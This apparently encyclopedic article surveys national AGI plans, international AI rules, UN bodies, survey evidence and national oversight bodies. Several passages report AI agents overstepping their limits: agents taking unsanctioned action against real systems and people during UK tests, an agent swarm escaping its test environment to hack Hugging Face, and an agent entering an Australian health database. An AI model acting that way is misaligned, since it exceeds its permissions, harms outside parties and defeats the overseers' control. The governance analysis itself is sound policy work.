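# National AGI strategies and international rules on advanced AI

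## What national AGI plans and international AI rules are

A national AGI plan sets out a government's aims, powers, institutions and timetable for preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that equals or surpasses human performance across most cognitive tasks. International rules on AI are the treaties, technical standards and political commitments that states have agreed to. National plans and international rules need to be compatible because a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, but those systems affect people everywhere. No binding agreement deals specifically with AGI. As of late 2026, states have one treaty on AI in general, which is not yet in force, as well as a UN scientific panel, a UN dialogue with no power to regulate, and voluntary codes.

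### Terms and thresholds

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter once a law uses the term to impose a duty. In a May 2026 briefing to former presidents of the UN General Assembly, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Jerome Glenn, who heads a futures-research group called the Millennium Project, split AGI into stages (Glenn, 2026). Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and he noted that some people think it has already arrived by that definition. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself, which he put two to five years away. Later AGI is the passage to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. A law telling developers to notify the government when they reach "AGI" might therefore apply today if it means early AGI, but not before 2028 if it means mid AGI. "Superintelligence" is also ambiguous, since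 US officials in 2026 also use "super intelligence" simply for AI, as in their name for the dialogue they agreed with China that September.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided both words and write instead about general-purpose AI, a wider class of models that can do many different tasks, whether or not they do them as well as people. Frontier AI is the part of that class at or near the state of the art, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that trains such models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It identifies 101 relevant instruments, of which only 42 define general-purpose AI or something equivalent.

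A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It lets lawmakers draw a line without arguing about intelligence. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about twelve days to do that many. California set its threshold ten times higher. Because training computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, the EU and South Korea also let an authority designate models individually.

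### How an AGI plan differs from an AI strategy

Much national AI policy is about getting more AI. Schwab and colleagues list its usual contents as access to computing power, skills, models that work in local languages, and domestic industry. For many governments, this is the more pressing half of AI policy. Such a strategy can treat AI as a range of products. If a product hurts someone, a regulator steps in where people use it, and the ministry revises the strategy in the next edition.

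That approach works badly for AGI because a developer fixes a model's capabilities in training, every product built on the model inherits them, and an inspector who looks at one product will not see them all. Some capabilities, such as giving serious help with biological or chemical weapons or resisting correction and shutdown, are dangerous well before adoption, when an adoption strategy cannot help. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. It had recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

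The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they make big decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. A government that accepts this has to decide in advance who may halt a training run or a release and on what evidence, which office to call in an emergency at night, and what the labour and finance ministries will do if a large share of office work disappears within a few years. The timetable of an AGI plan should depend mainly on what the systems can do, and only secondarily on budget years. A country without a frontier developer has no training run to halt, so its plan will rely more on what it buys, what it allows onto its market and what it asks for abroad.

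### Kinds of international rule

People use "agreement" for arrangements that bind states to very different degrees.

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that consent to it. A state normally signs first, which obliges it only not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It then accepts the treaty's duties by ratifying it, usually after a vote in parliament, and those duties bind it once the treaty is in force. From then on, a government cannot use its own national law to excuse a breach.

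A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can join the convention without joining the protocol. In the standard example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research and general cooperation on protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals two years later.

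Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where experts agree how to test, document or describe a product. No state has to adopt a standard unless a law or treaty refers to it. EU law does refer to standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models, so companies cannot yet rely on this presumption for them.

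Political declarations record what governments intend, and a government that breaks one risks its reputation but faces no legal penalty. Examples include the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries wrote in 2023 for developers of advanced AI, and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. These declarations can still influence legislation. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that Japan had based both its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on the OECD principles, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

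### What it means for a plan to be consistent

A national plan is consistent with international rules if it does not contradict any international duty, carries out the duties that apply, and provides what the international system needs from the state.

The easiest failure to spot is a national plan that contradicts an international rule. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI. According to the Council's summary, parties to the treaty must give people an effective way to complain to the authorities about AI systems. A party would breach the treaty if its plan let an AI system decide welfare claims and gave people no way to complain.

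Carrying out a duty usually requires domestic law, though not always a new law. When the EU ratified that treaty in May 2026, it declared it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act, which it had passed two years earlier.

Planners are most likely to overlook the need to supply information to international bodies. A government cannot report what its own developers never had to tell it, and Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the rules they examined on assessing the large-scale risks of general-purpose AI require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

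### The only AI treaty

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where governments and companies use AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and one ratification, by the EU.

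One ratification is well short of the five the treaty needs, three of which must come from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the day after that October count, the treaty could not have been in force before February 2027.

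Once the treaty is in force, parties will have to ensure that AI activities respect principles such as privacy, accountability and human dignity. They will have to arrange repeated assessments of the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and their authorities must be able to ban or suspend certain uses. Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's provisions directly to private companies or take "other measures" to the same end. Norway has declared that it will apply the provisions directly, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. A Conference of the Parties, made up of official representatives, will examine how far the parties have met their obligations.

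Very little of the text is designed to address AGI. Schwab and colleagues examined it in an August 2026 paper and concluded that it creates no duty aimed at general-purpose AI. Its risk provisions cover AI systems in general, and it mentions neither loss of control over AI nor help with weapons of mass destruction. A general-purpose model is still an AI system, so a party would have to assess what a public authority does with one, but no duty depends on how capable the model is.

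The exemptions probably matter more. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, except where testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion is sensible for most software, but for AGI it leaves out much of the period in which things could go wrong. The exception for testing might still cover incidents like the ones the UK institute recorded.

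### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, where the panel presents its findings. Neither body can make or enforce rules, as the UN stresses in its Q&A on the panel.

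The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The preliminary report is mainly about general-purpose AI; AGI and superintelligence appear in the opening chapter as labels that the field has sometimes used. The panel's members wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and weak risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. They found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Bengio also chairs a separate assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts under a mandate from the 2023 Bletchley summit rather than the General Assembly.

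In his May slides, Glenn reports Bengio as saying that there is "no AGI working group in the UN AI Panel" and that one group covers misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) along with related security and safety issues. The remark is second-hand, and Glenn has a stake in the matter, since in the same slides he asks for such a working group and includes a call for a UN convention on AGI. In its questions and answers, the UN says only that the panel forms working groups "as needed". The July report has chapters on seven domains, none named for AGI, which is consistent with the remark but doesn't prove it. The remark also included a prediction that the panel would mention AI deception but leave out loss of control as a plausible consequence. However, the published summary does raise the problem of control.

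The first Global Dialogue, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew nearly 4,000 people. Secretary-General António Guterres put safety first among four priorities and called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to verify risks, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The Estonian co-chair had the more modest aim of understanding differences better and finding where countries converge. On the second day, the facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization said harmonised rules were neither realistic nor entirely necessary, and compared AI governance to electrical plugs, for which adapters are enough.

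Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal in that session, which it called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the next Dialogue, countries would agree on shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, incident reports that other countries can use, and ways of testing models in many languages. They would recognise one another's tests and audits later. The proposal is not binding, but it shows what information national plans may have to supply by about 2027, when the United Nations plans to hold the next Dialogue in New York.

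### Rules that travel without a treaty

The EU's AI Act is law only in the EU, but it covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the Act changes how models are built elsewhere. Christoph argued in 2026 that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and only give European customers more paperwork, because the expensive work of building the model is already done. Under data protection rules, by contrast, firms had to rebuild their systems to comply and then had no reason to keep a weaker version. Iradukunda, however, pointed out in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is costly, so signatories will tend to follow the code everywhere.

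Iradukunda's argument looks stronger for frontier models, and Christoph himself allows an exception for them. But the argument applies only to companies that sign the code. No other government in the sample has copied the Act's class of general-purpose models by name.

The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links the government bodies that test models, which makes it a natural place to agree on testing methods. But of the eleven jurisdictions in the Schwab sample that have an evaluation body, only the EU has one with the power to act on its findings. In the UK, companies choose which models to submit.

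In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. It could bind only the states that join its founding charter, so planners would need to check the charter and member list before treating it as a source of international rules.

Almost everything described above leaves out military AI. The UN panel's mandate is non-military, Guterres described the Dialogue as covering civilian AI, the Council of Europe treaty leaves out defence, and the AI Act excludes systems that serve only military or national-security purposes. An AGI project run by a defence ministry could therefore fall outside all four.

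### Four models from other fields

There is no AGI agreement to copy, so the nearest evidence comes from fields where states have already had to make national policy fit international rules. The Paris Agreement on climate uses reviewed pledges, where each state writes its own commitments and all states examine them together at intervals. Civil aviation uses audited regulators, where an international body checks whether each country's regulator meets a common standard and leaves the companies to that regulator. Nuclear agreements use inspected facilities, where states declare their sites and materials and inspectors visit to check. Arms control sets limits between rivals, where states that distrust each other cap particular capabilities and warn one another of incidents.

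## Why plan nationally with international rules in view, and the objections

The case for fitting a national plan to international rules, most of which do not exist yet, starts with harm that crosses borders. In July 2026 a swarm of agents from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Even a very strict Australian law would probably not have covered OpenAI's training runs in the United States. Some harms are domestic, though. If AGI replaces a country's office workers, its own ministries will have to deal with the unemployment, regardless of any treaty.

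For now, only states can enforce rules against cross-border harm. On its own territory, a state can refuse a company a licence beforehand. It can also enter a data centre uninvited, fine the company or jail its directors, which the UN cannot do. An international rule on training or releasing AGI would therefore have to work through national law and national inspectors. Glenn, in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, argues that national licensing systems and a UN agency might take years to create, and that nothing stops the race to AGI in the meantime.

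A country could build this machinery for its own needs and adapt it to international rules later, but some provisions are much easier to include in the first bill than to add afterwards. A clause that lets the authority pass confidential test results to a foreign counterpart takes only a few lines. A government that leaves it out may need a second act of parliament before it can lawfully share those results.

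### The Millennium Project's surveys

The Millennium Project, which Glenn heads, turned this argument into proposals and asked several hundred people about them. In the first phase, it put 22 questions to 55 experts from the United States, China, the EU, Russia, the UK and Canada. Its staff used the answers to draw up 41 possible requirements and five models of global governance, which a wider panel then rated in a Delphi survey. In a Delphi, participants can revise their answers after reading what others wrote. The classic version runs in rounds, but participants in this one could return as often as they liked until the deadline.

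The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. Later accounts of what appears to be the same panel give other totals. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from The Millennium Project, reports 335 people, and Glenn's essay reports 299 people from 47 countries. The survey defined AGI as a system that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least as well as people. This is close to what Glenn now calls mid AGI, and no such system existed when participants rated the rules.

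The design covers only nonmilitary systems and has a national level and a UN level. A developer would have to prove its system safe in an initial audit. The national government would run the licensing, arrange unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties and write liability law for AGI. A UN agency would certify the country's licensing procedures, much as an aviation body audits national regulators, and would watch for early signs of superintelligence.

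The text is inconsistent about what the agency certifies. In most places it is the national procedure, but in one item the developer proves safety before "UN certification of a national license", which would involve the agency in every licence. An agency that certifies procedures can examine each regulator every few years, but certifying licences means deciding on each AGI system, which a government with a frontier developer is much less likely to accept.

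Participants rated how effective each of the five global models would be. The first column below shows the Project's own figures, and the second shows figures from its raw counts.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, with narrow AI systems doing the monitoring | 51% | 20% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency, with some functions left to the UN's telecoms and development bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 24% | 184 |
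| AGI that emerges from many developers and that no one owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few computing centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

This ranking is weak evidence. The first-place model had 90 favourable ratings out of 179, and the second had 85 out of 184. Even in a random sample of that size, each percentage could easily be off by seven points, and this sample was not random, because the Project's national branches and contacts recruited the panel. Of those who gave their gender, 76 per cent were men; 39 per cent of the panel came from Europe and 3 per cent from Africa. People who complete a survey about global AGI governance probably think better of global governance than most, yet only one model was rated favourably by half of those who rated it.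 The low ratings separate the options more clearly. More than a third of those who rated the supervised computing centres expected little from them, compared with a fifth for the first-place model.

Support for national licensing was lukewarm. Participants scored seven design concepts for the UN agency, and 39 per cent gave national licensing procedures a 9 or 10, which put them fifth. A way to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules got 70 per cent, and compliance with a possible UN convention got 57 per cent. The 61 per cent who scored licensing lower did not necessarily oppose it, since some may have given it an 8. The bigger problem is that the question was about what to include in a UN agency that certifies national licensing, and participants never rated that arrangement against the alternatives. The survey is therefore better evidence about which features people want than about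 whether the two-level design is right.

### Four proposals to the former presidents

Based on this study, the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel. The Council consists of the current president of the Assembly and all living former ones, according to the Millennium Project. The blogger dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, likens it to Britain's House of Lords, although the Lords, unlike the Council, vote on legislation. The Council is not a UN organ, despite its name, but the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported the panel's findings as a warning from the United Nations.

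The panel's nine members, including Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue of China, prepared their report for the Council's meeting in Bratislava in April 2025. In the Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)*, all the members agree that developers may achieve AGI this decade. Because governance systems take years to set up, the panel wants the General Assembly to hold a session solely on AGI and consider four proposals there.

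A Global AGI Observatory would track research and development and give member states early warnings. It would depend on national governments for much of its information, because developers have no duty to report to the UN.

The proposed international certification system would identify best practices and certify that an AGI is secure, under control and not deceptive. But the panel itself says that leading developers have no viable way yet to prevent the gravest risks with high confidence. For now, a certifier could check how a company guards and tests its models, but could not honestly certify that an AGI will stay under control.

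A UN framework convention would sort AGI into tiers of risk, with responses ranging from standards and licensing to joint research facilities for the riskiest work. It would also set red lines that no developer may cross.

The last proposal is only to study whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Glenn thinks AGI would be much harder to manage, since uranium "cannot re-write its own atomic code".

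Not much has come of this. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) says the panel's report went to the President of the General Assembly, followed by briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the President. At least two public letters have called for the special session. One, described in Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, also asked for a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention with separate parts on narrow AI and AGI. The other was released through the Club of Rome, an international think tank. Fucsko's *A Necessary Precaution* (2026) calls it part of an emerging body of anticipatory governance. But in May 2026, a year after the report, Glenn's slides still listed a request by member states for the session under "For Discussion", which suggests that no state had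 made one.

The UN has meanwhile begun to do part of the observatory's job by other means. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel published a brief in September 2026 on the Hugging Face attack and the loss of human control, warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September, in what the Center on International Cooperation describes as its first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Work on the convention and the agency has not gone beyond drafting by advocates. Glenn's slides mention treaty text from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, a draft resolution for willing states to study an agency, and a plan for model national legislation.

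### Sovereignty and enforcement

The United States, whose companies lead the field, is also the firmest opponent of global governance. It does not oppose every UN body. In August 2025 it let the General Assembly create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its officials object to global control of AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework and offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security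 Council that "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

Kratsios added that American representatives would legislate for Americans, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." Taken at his word, he was arguing for national plans. A plan that keeps licensing at home, uses shared definitions and sends incident reports abroad needs no global regulator. The United States also reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents that month, so it will accept some commitments. But Kratsios's objection does rule out the Millennium Project's design, in which a UN agency would certify American licensing. His "permissionless innovation" also leaves little room for an American licence.

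China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But when leaders of more than twenty mostly European countries called for mandatory safety measures for advanced AI before the Assembly met, neither China nor the United States supported them, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI*.

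Several participants in the Delphi survey doubted that the UN could enforce anything. They pointed out that it had not stopped nuclear proliferation or landmines, even though inspectors can see those weapons. The design addresses this by leaving enforcement to states. But a state has little reason to punish its own leading developer, and a UN agency that can only withhold a certificate cannot change that unless the certificate is worth having. One participant suggested giving developers who volunteer for monitoring early access to the most advanced chips. American companies design most of those chips, so this would also need the US government's consent. Another participant asked how a civilian agency would control military AGI, which the design does not address because it covers only nonmilitary systems.

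### Races, mismatches and definitions

A national plan can also turn into a plan to win. Trump told the Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and promised to keep the American lead. Glenn says decent motives feed the same race. If every company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals, each feels a duty to get there first, and they all cut corners. He thinks the same applies to national military projects.

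Governments will write national AGI plans whether or not anyone wants them to, and a plan that ignores other countries' limits is more likely to become a plan to win a race. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they aren't in the race. These arguments are much weaker for the United States and China. A licensing office in a government that has promised to win will find it hard to refuse a licence to the national champion, even if its statute fits a treaty well.

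Early national rules may also fit badly with whatever states agree later. Existing rules already differ: a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but falls below California's threshold. Such thresholds become hard to change once companies have built their compliance around them and courts have interpreted them. Legislators can make them easier to change by putting them in regulations that a minister can amend and by giving them an expiry date. One Delphi participant wanted time limits on all rules, with no "forever clause". Waiting would not remove the problem, because the EU and California have already legislated. A country that starts now can at least choose which of them to match.

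Another objection is that nobody can plan for something they cannot define. The panel's own terms of reference state that AGI has no universally accepted definition, and its report uses two. Several Delphi participants expected endless disputes over where narrow AI stops and AGI begins, and the model with a UN division for each came last. One thought no global model would work until AGI was a mature technology with well-known dangers. Glenn says it is short-sighted to call such planning premature, because AGI could spread across the internet before the rules are ready.

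A better reply is that a plan needs triggers more than a definition. According to Glenn's slides, the head of Microsoft's AI division would shut down a system that could, without human involvement, improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Testers could look for most of these abilities, though a goal that a system has set for itself may be hard to recognise. A government can adopt such a list on its own and correct it the next year. The objection is stronger against a treaty, because each party would push for wording that exempts its own systems.

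### National rules first, or a treaty first

Those who want the treaty first can point to the race and to mismatched national rules. If one country licenses strictly and its neighbour does not, developers may move next door. According to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, Secretary-General Guterres told the Assembly in September 2026 that governance could not be left to individual countries, and called for a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. The gap between 57 per cent for a convention and 39 per cent for national licensing may suggest that the Delphi panel leaned the same way.

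Even the Council of Europe's treaty, which requires little of AGI developers, cannot take effect until more than two years after it opened for signature. A government that waits for a treaty on AGI could easily reach 2028, when Glenn's estimate for mid AGI begins, without any inspectors who know how to test an AI model. National experience also gives negotiators something to work from. One Delphi participant suggested that the UN build its model from national ones, because countries would find it easier to approve.

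Much of the disagreement over whether national rules or international agreement should come first goes away if the order depends on the duty. Some duties, such as incident reporting, testing capacity and the legal power to stop a dangerous release, benefit a country even when no one else adopts them, so there is no reason to wait for a treaty. Others, such as a cap on training or a long pause, would seriously disadvantage any country that adopted them alone, so at least the leading states have to agree first.

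Countries could make narrow international agreements alongside national legislation. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that countries start with rules everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Millennium Project's recommendations to governments also combine international and national measures. The first is to comply with a "potential forthcoming" UN convention and the next is to set up licensing, which in practice means passing a national law that leaves room for the treaty.

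### One project or coalition instead of many plans

Aligning dozens of national plans is slow, and some people would prefer an alternative, such as a joint project. In the Delphi version, states would put the most powerful chips into a few supervised computing centres, and a treaty would give every party equal rights to use them. If it worked, members would have no reason to race one another, and inspectors would have only a few sites to monitor. The expert panel wanted something similar for the riskiest research.

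The objections from Delphi participants were mostly practical. Companies would lose the profits that pay for AGI, and governments would have to hand over capabilities they had built to gain an advantage over rivals. The centres would be an extremely attractive target for hackers. States outside the treaty could carry on without any rules. Some joint projects also have aims other than safety. In September 2026, President Macron proposed that countries pool their investment in an advanced open-source model so that none becomes a "vassal" of a major power. That would reduce dependence on the United States and China, but it would also add another frontier developer to the race.

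The other alternative is a coalition under one leading state. Helberg set out the American version at the Pax Silica summit in Washington, where he called for partnerships among free-market economies instead of global rules. A smaller group with shared interests can agree faster, and it may have more leverage. One Delphi participant thought trade blocs and military alliances were "by far the most effective levels" for influencing both commercial and military research. But a coalition is only as cautious as its leader, and Helberg told governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. The American coalition would also leave out China. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that technology cliques raise the risk of incompatible systems and endanger global security, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses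 Global AI Governance*. China has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about incompatible systems is reasonable.

Both alternatives would still require work by national governments. Members of a joint project would have to stop anyone else on their territory from training an equally powerful model. They would need a legal threshold, inspectors who can find an undeclared data centre, and penalties large enough to deter a very rich company. A coalition that shares chips would need an office in each member country that can confirm where the chips went.

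## Setting up a national body for AGI

A country that joins a treaty, a joint project or a coalition needs an office in its own government to do the work. Several governments already have a body that does part of it. Only one of these bodies, a Pentagon committee, was created by a law that mentions AGI by name, and it has no power over the companies that might build AGI.

### The bodies that exist

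President Trump announced the US Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge. An executive order had just replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition agency), the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office.

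In a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump tells the Force to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on how Washington should respond, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. The post did not indicate what authority the Force has, and nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

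The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to create the Pentagon committee of that name by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and most of the other named members are deputy heads of the armed services and under secretaries. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, forecast how such systems might develop, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing them. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, with a public version, and the committee ends on 31 December 2027. The statute does not define AGI, as the legal-analysis site Lawfare points out.

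Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting. The committee may still have started on time, since the Pentagon does not have to announce either step. The January report may be the first public sign of the committee.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry and tests frontier models. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. China has no single equivalent. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, reviews generative AI services before the public can use them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and laboratories launched in 2025, deals with foreign safety institutes. South Korea has a presidential committee for strategy, a science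 ministry that enforces its AI Basic Act, and a testing institute in a state research laboratory.

| Body | Main job | Power over developers | Staff | Role abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal policy and keep the US ahead | None announced | Officials who also hold other posts | None announced |
| US AI Futures Steering Committee | Prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI and AGI | None | Senior officials, no dedicated staff | None in its statute |
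| UK AI Security Institute | Test frontier models and study safeguards | None; companies cooperate by choice | Over 100 technical staff | Joint tests with other institutes |
| EU AI Office | Enforce model rules and support European AI | Documents, evaluations, fines, withdrawal from the market | Over 100 | Works with other institutes for the EU |
| China's regulator and safety association | Control public services; exchange safety research | Regulator can stop a service; association has none | Regulator's own; association draws on its members | Association meets foreign institutes |
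| South Korea's ministry and institute | Enforce the AI Basic Act; test models | Ministry can investigate and order corrections | Civil servants; a small research staff | Institute works with its counterparts |

### Mandate

A national body could forecast what AI will be able to do, write emergency plans, regulate developers and negotiate abroad. Forecasting and emergency planning belong together because a plan is useful only if someone recognises when a system has crossed a line, and the people who watch capabilities can do that. But a body that only forecasts and plans can finish its report and change nothing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the Pentagon committee will turn into "a box-checking exercise". If the committee started late, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due.

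The case for putting regulation in a separate office is stronger, because a company will be more guarded with forecasters if their office can also fine it. But the two offices must then share information quickly, or the forecasters will see a danger and have no way to act on it. It is harder to decide where negotiation belongs, because diplomats know how to reach agreements but usually can't judge whether a proposed test would catch a dangerous model. The national body should at least supply the delegation's technical experts.

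A national body's mandate has to cover the most likely accidents. The Pentagon committee's list covers the use of AI by the department and by America's adversaries. It does not include planning for an American company losing control of its own system, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. The Force's mandate comes closer, since Townhall reports that the Force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond.

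### Place in government

An office directly under the president or prime minister can get ministries to cooperate, which matters because AGI would affect almost all of them. But the office depends on that leader's attention, and a successor can easily abolish it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports a similar complaint from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

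A security ministry already has cleared staff, secure rooms and around-the-clock staffing. However, its habits are wrong for much of the job. It looks for enemies, and an AI that escapes from a test environment may not be working for anyone. Clayton's appointment also puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Foreign governments may hesitate to tell him about a flaw in one of their own systems if they suspect his agencies would rather exploit it.

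Regulators last longer than technical institutes and have legal powers, but they can act only within their statutes, which may predate the problem. Technical institutes can more easily recruit specialists and get companies to talk to them, but they can't issue binding orders.

A small hub that connects existing agencies could combine these strengths. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) proposes one modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the US created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pool intelligence from separate agencies. That center plans counterterrorism work across the government but is barred by law from directing operations. The AI hub would likewise combine threat reports, run exercises and prepare joint plans without controlling AI development. Participants in the roundtable behind the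 proposal were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", because the original relied on secrecy and government dominance, while private companies do most AI research today.

The Force looks a bit like this hub, and the counterterrorism center also sits under the Director of National Intelligence. Unlike the Force, though, the center has its own full-time analysts. The Force does have a counterpart in one department, Justice, which in November announced a task force to organise its AI cases and act as its main point of contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A hub needs a contact like that in every ministry, or its requests will sit in a general inbox.

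A country without a frontier developer could probably manage with a few people in the leader's office and a technical institute that answers their questions.

### Powers over developers

Voluntary cooperation is quick to arrange, and Britain's institute has learned a great deal from it. But it works only as long as the company wants to cooperate. It is least reliable when a developer is weeks behind a rival and has just found something alarming in its own tests.

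The EU has gone furthest among the six. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a model's developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main gap is that these rules mostly apply to models on the EU market. A developer in California could run a dangerous system internally for months before the AI Office had any authority over it.

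A national body needs substantial penalties as well as legal powers. South Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

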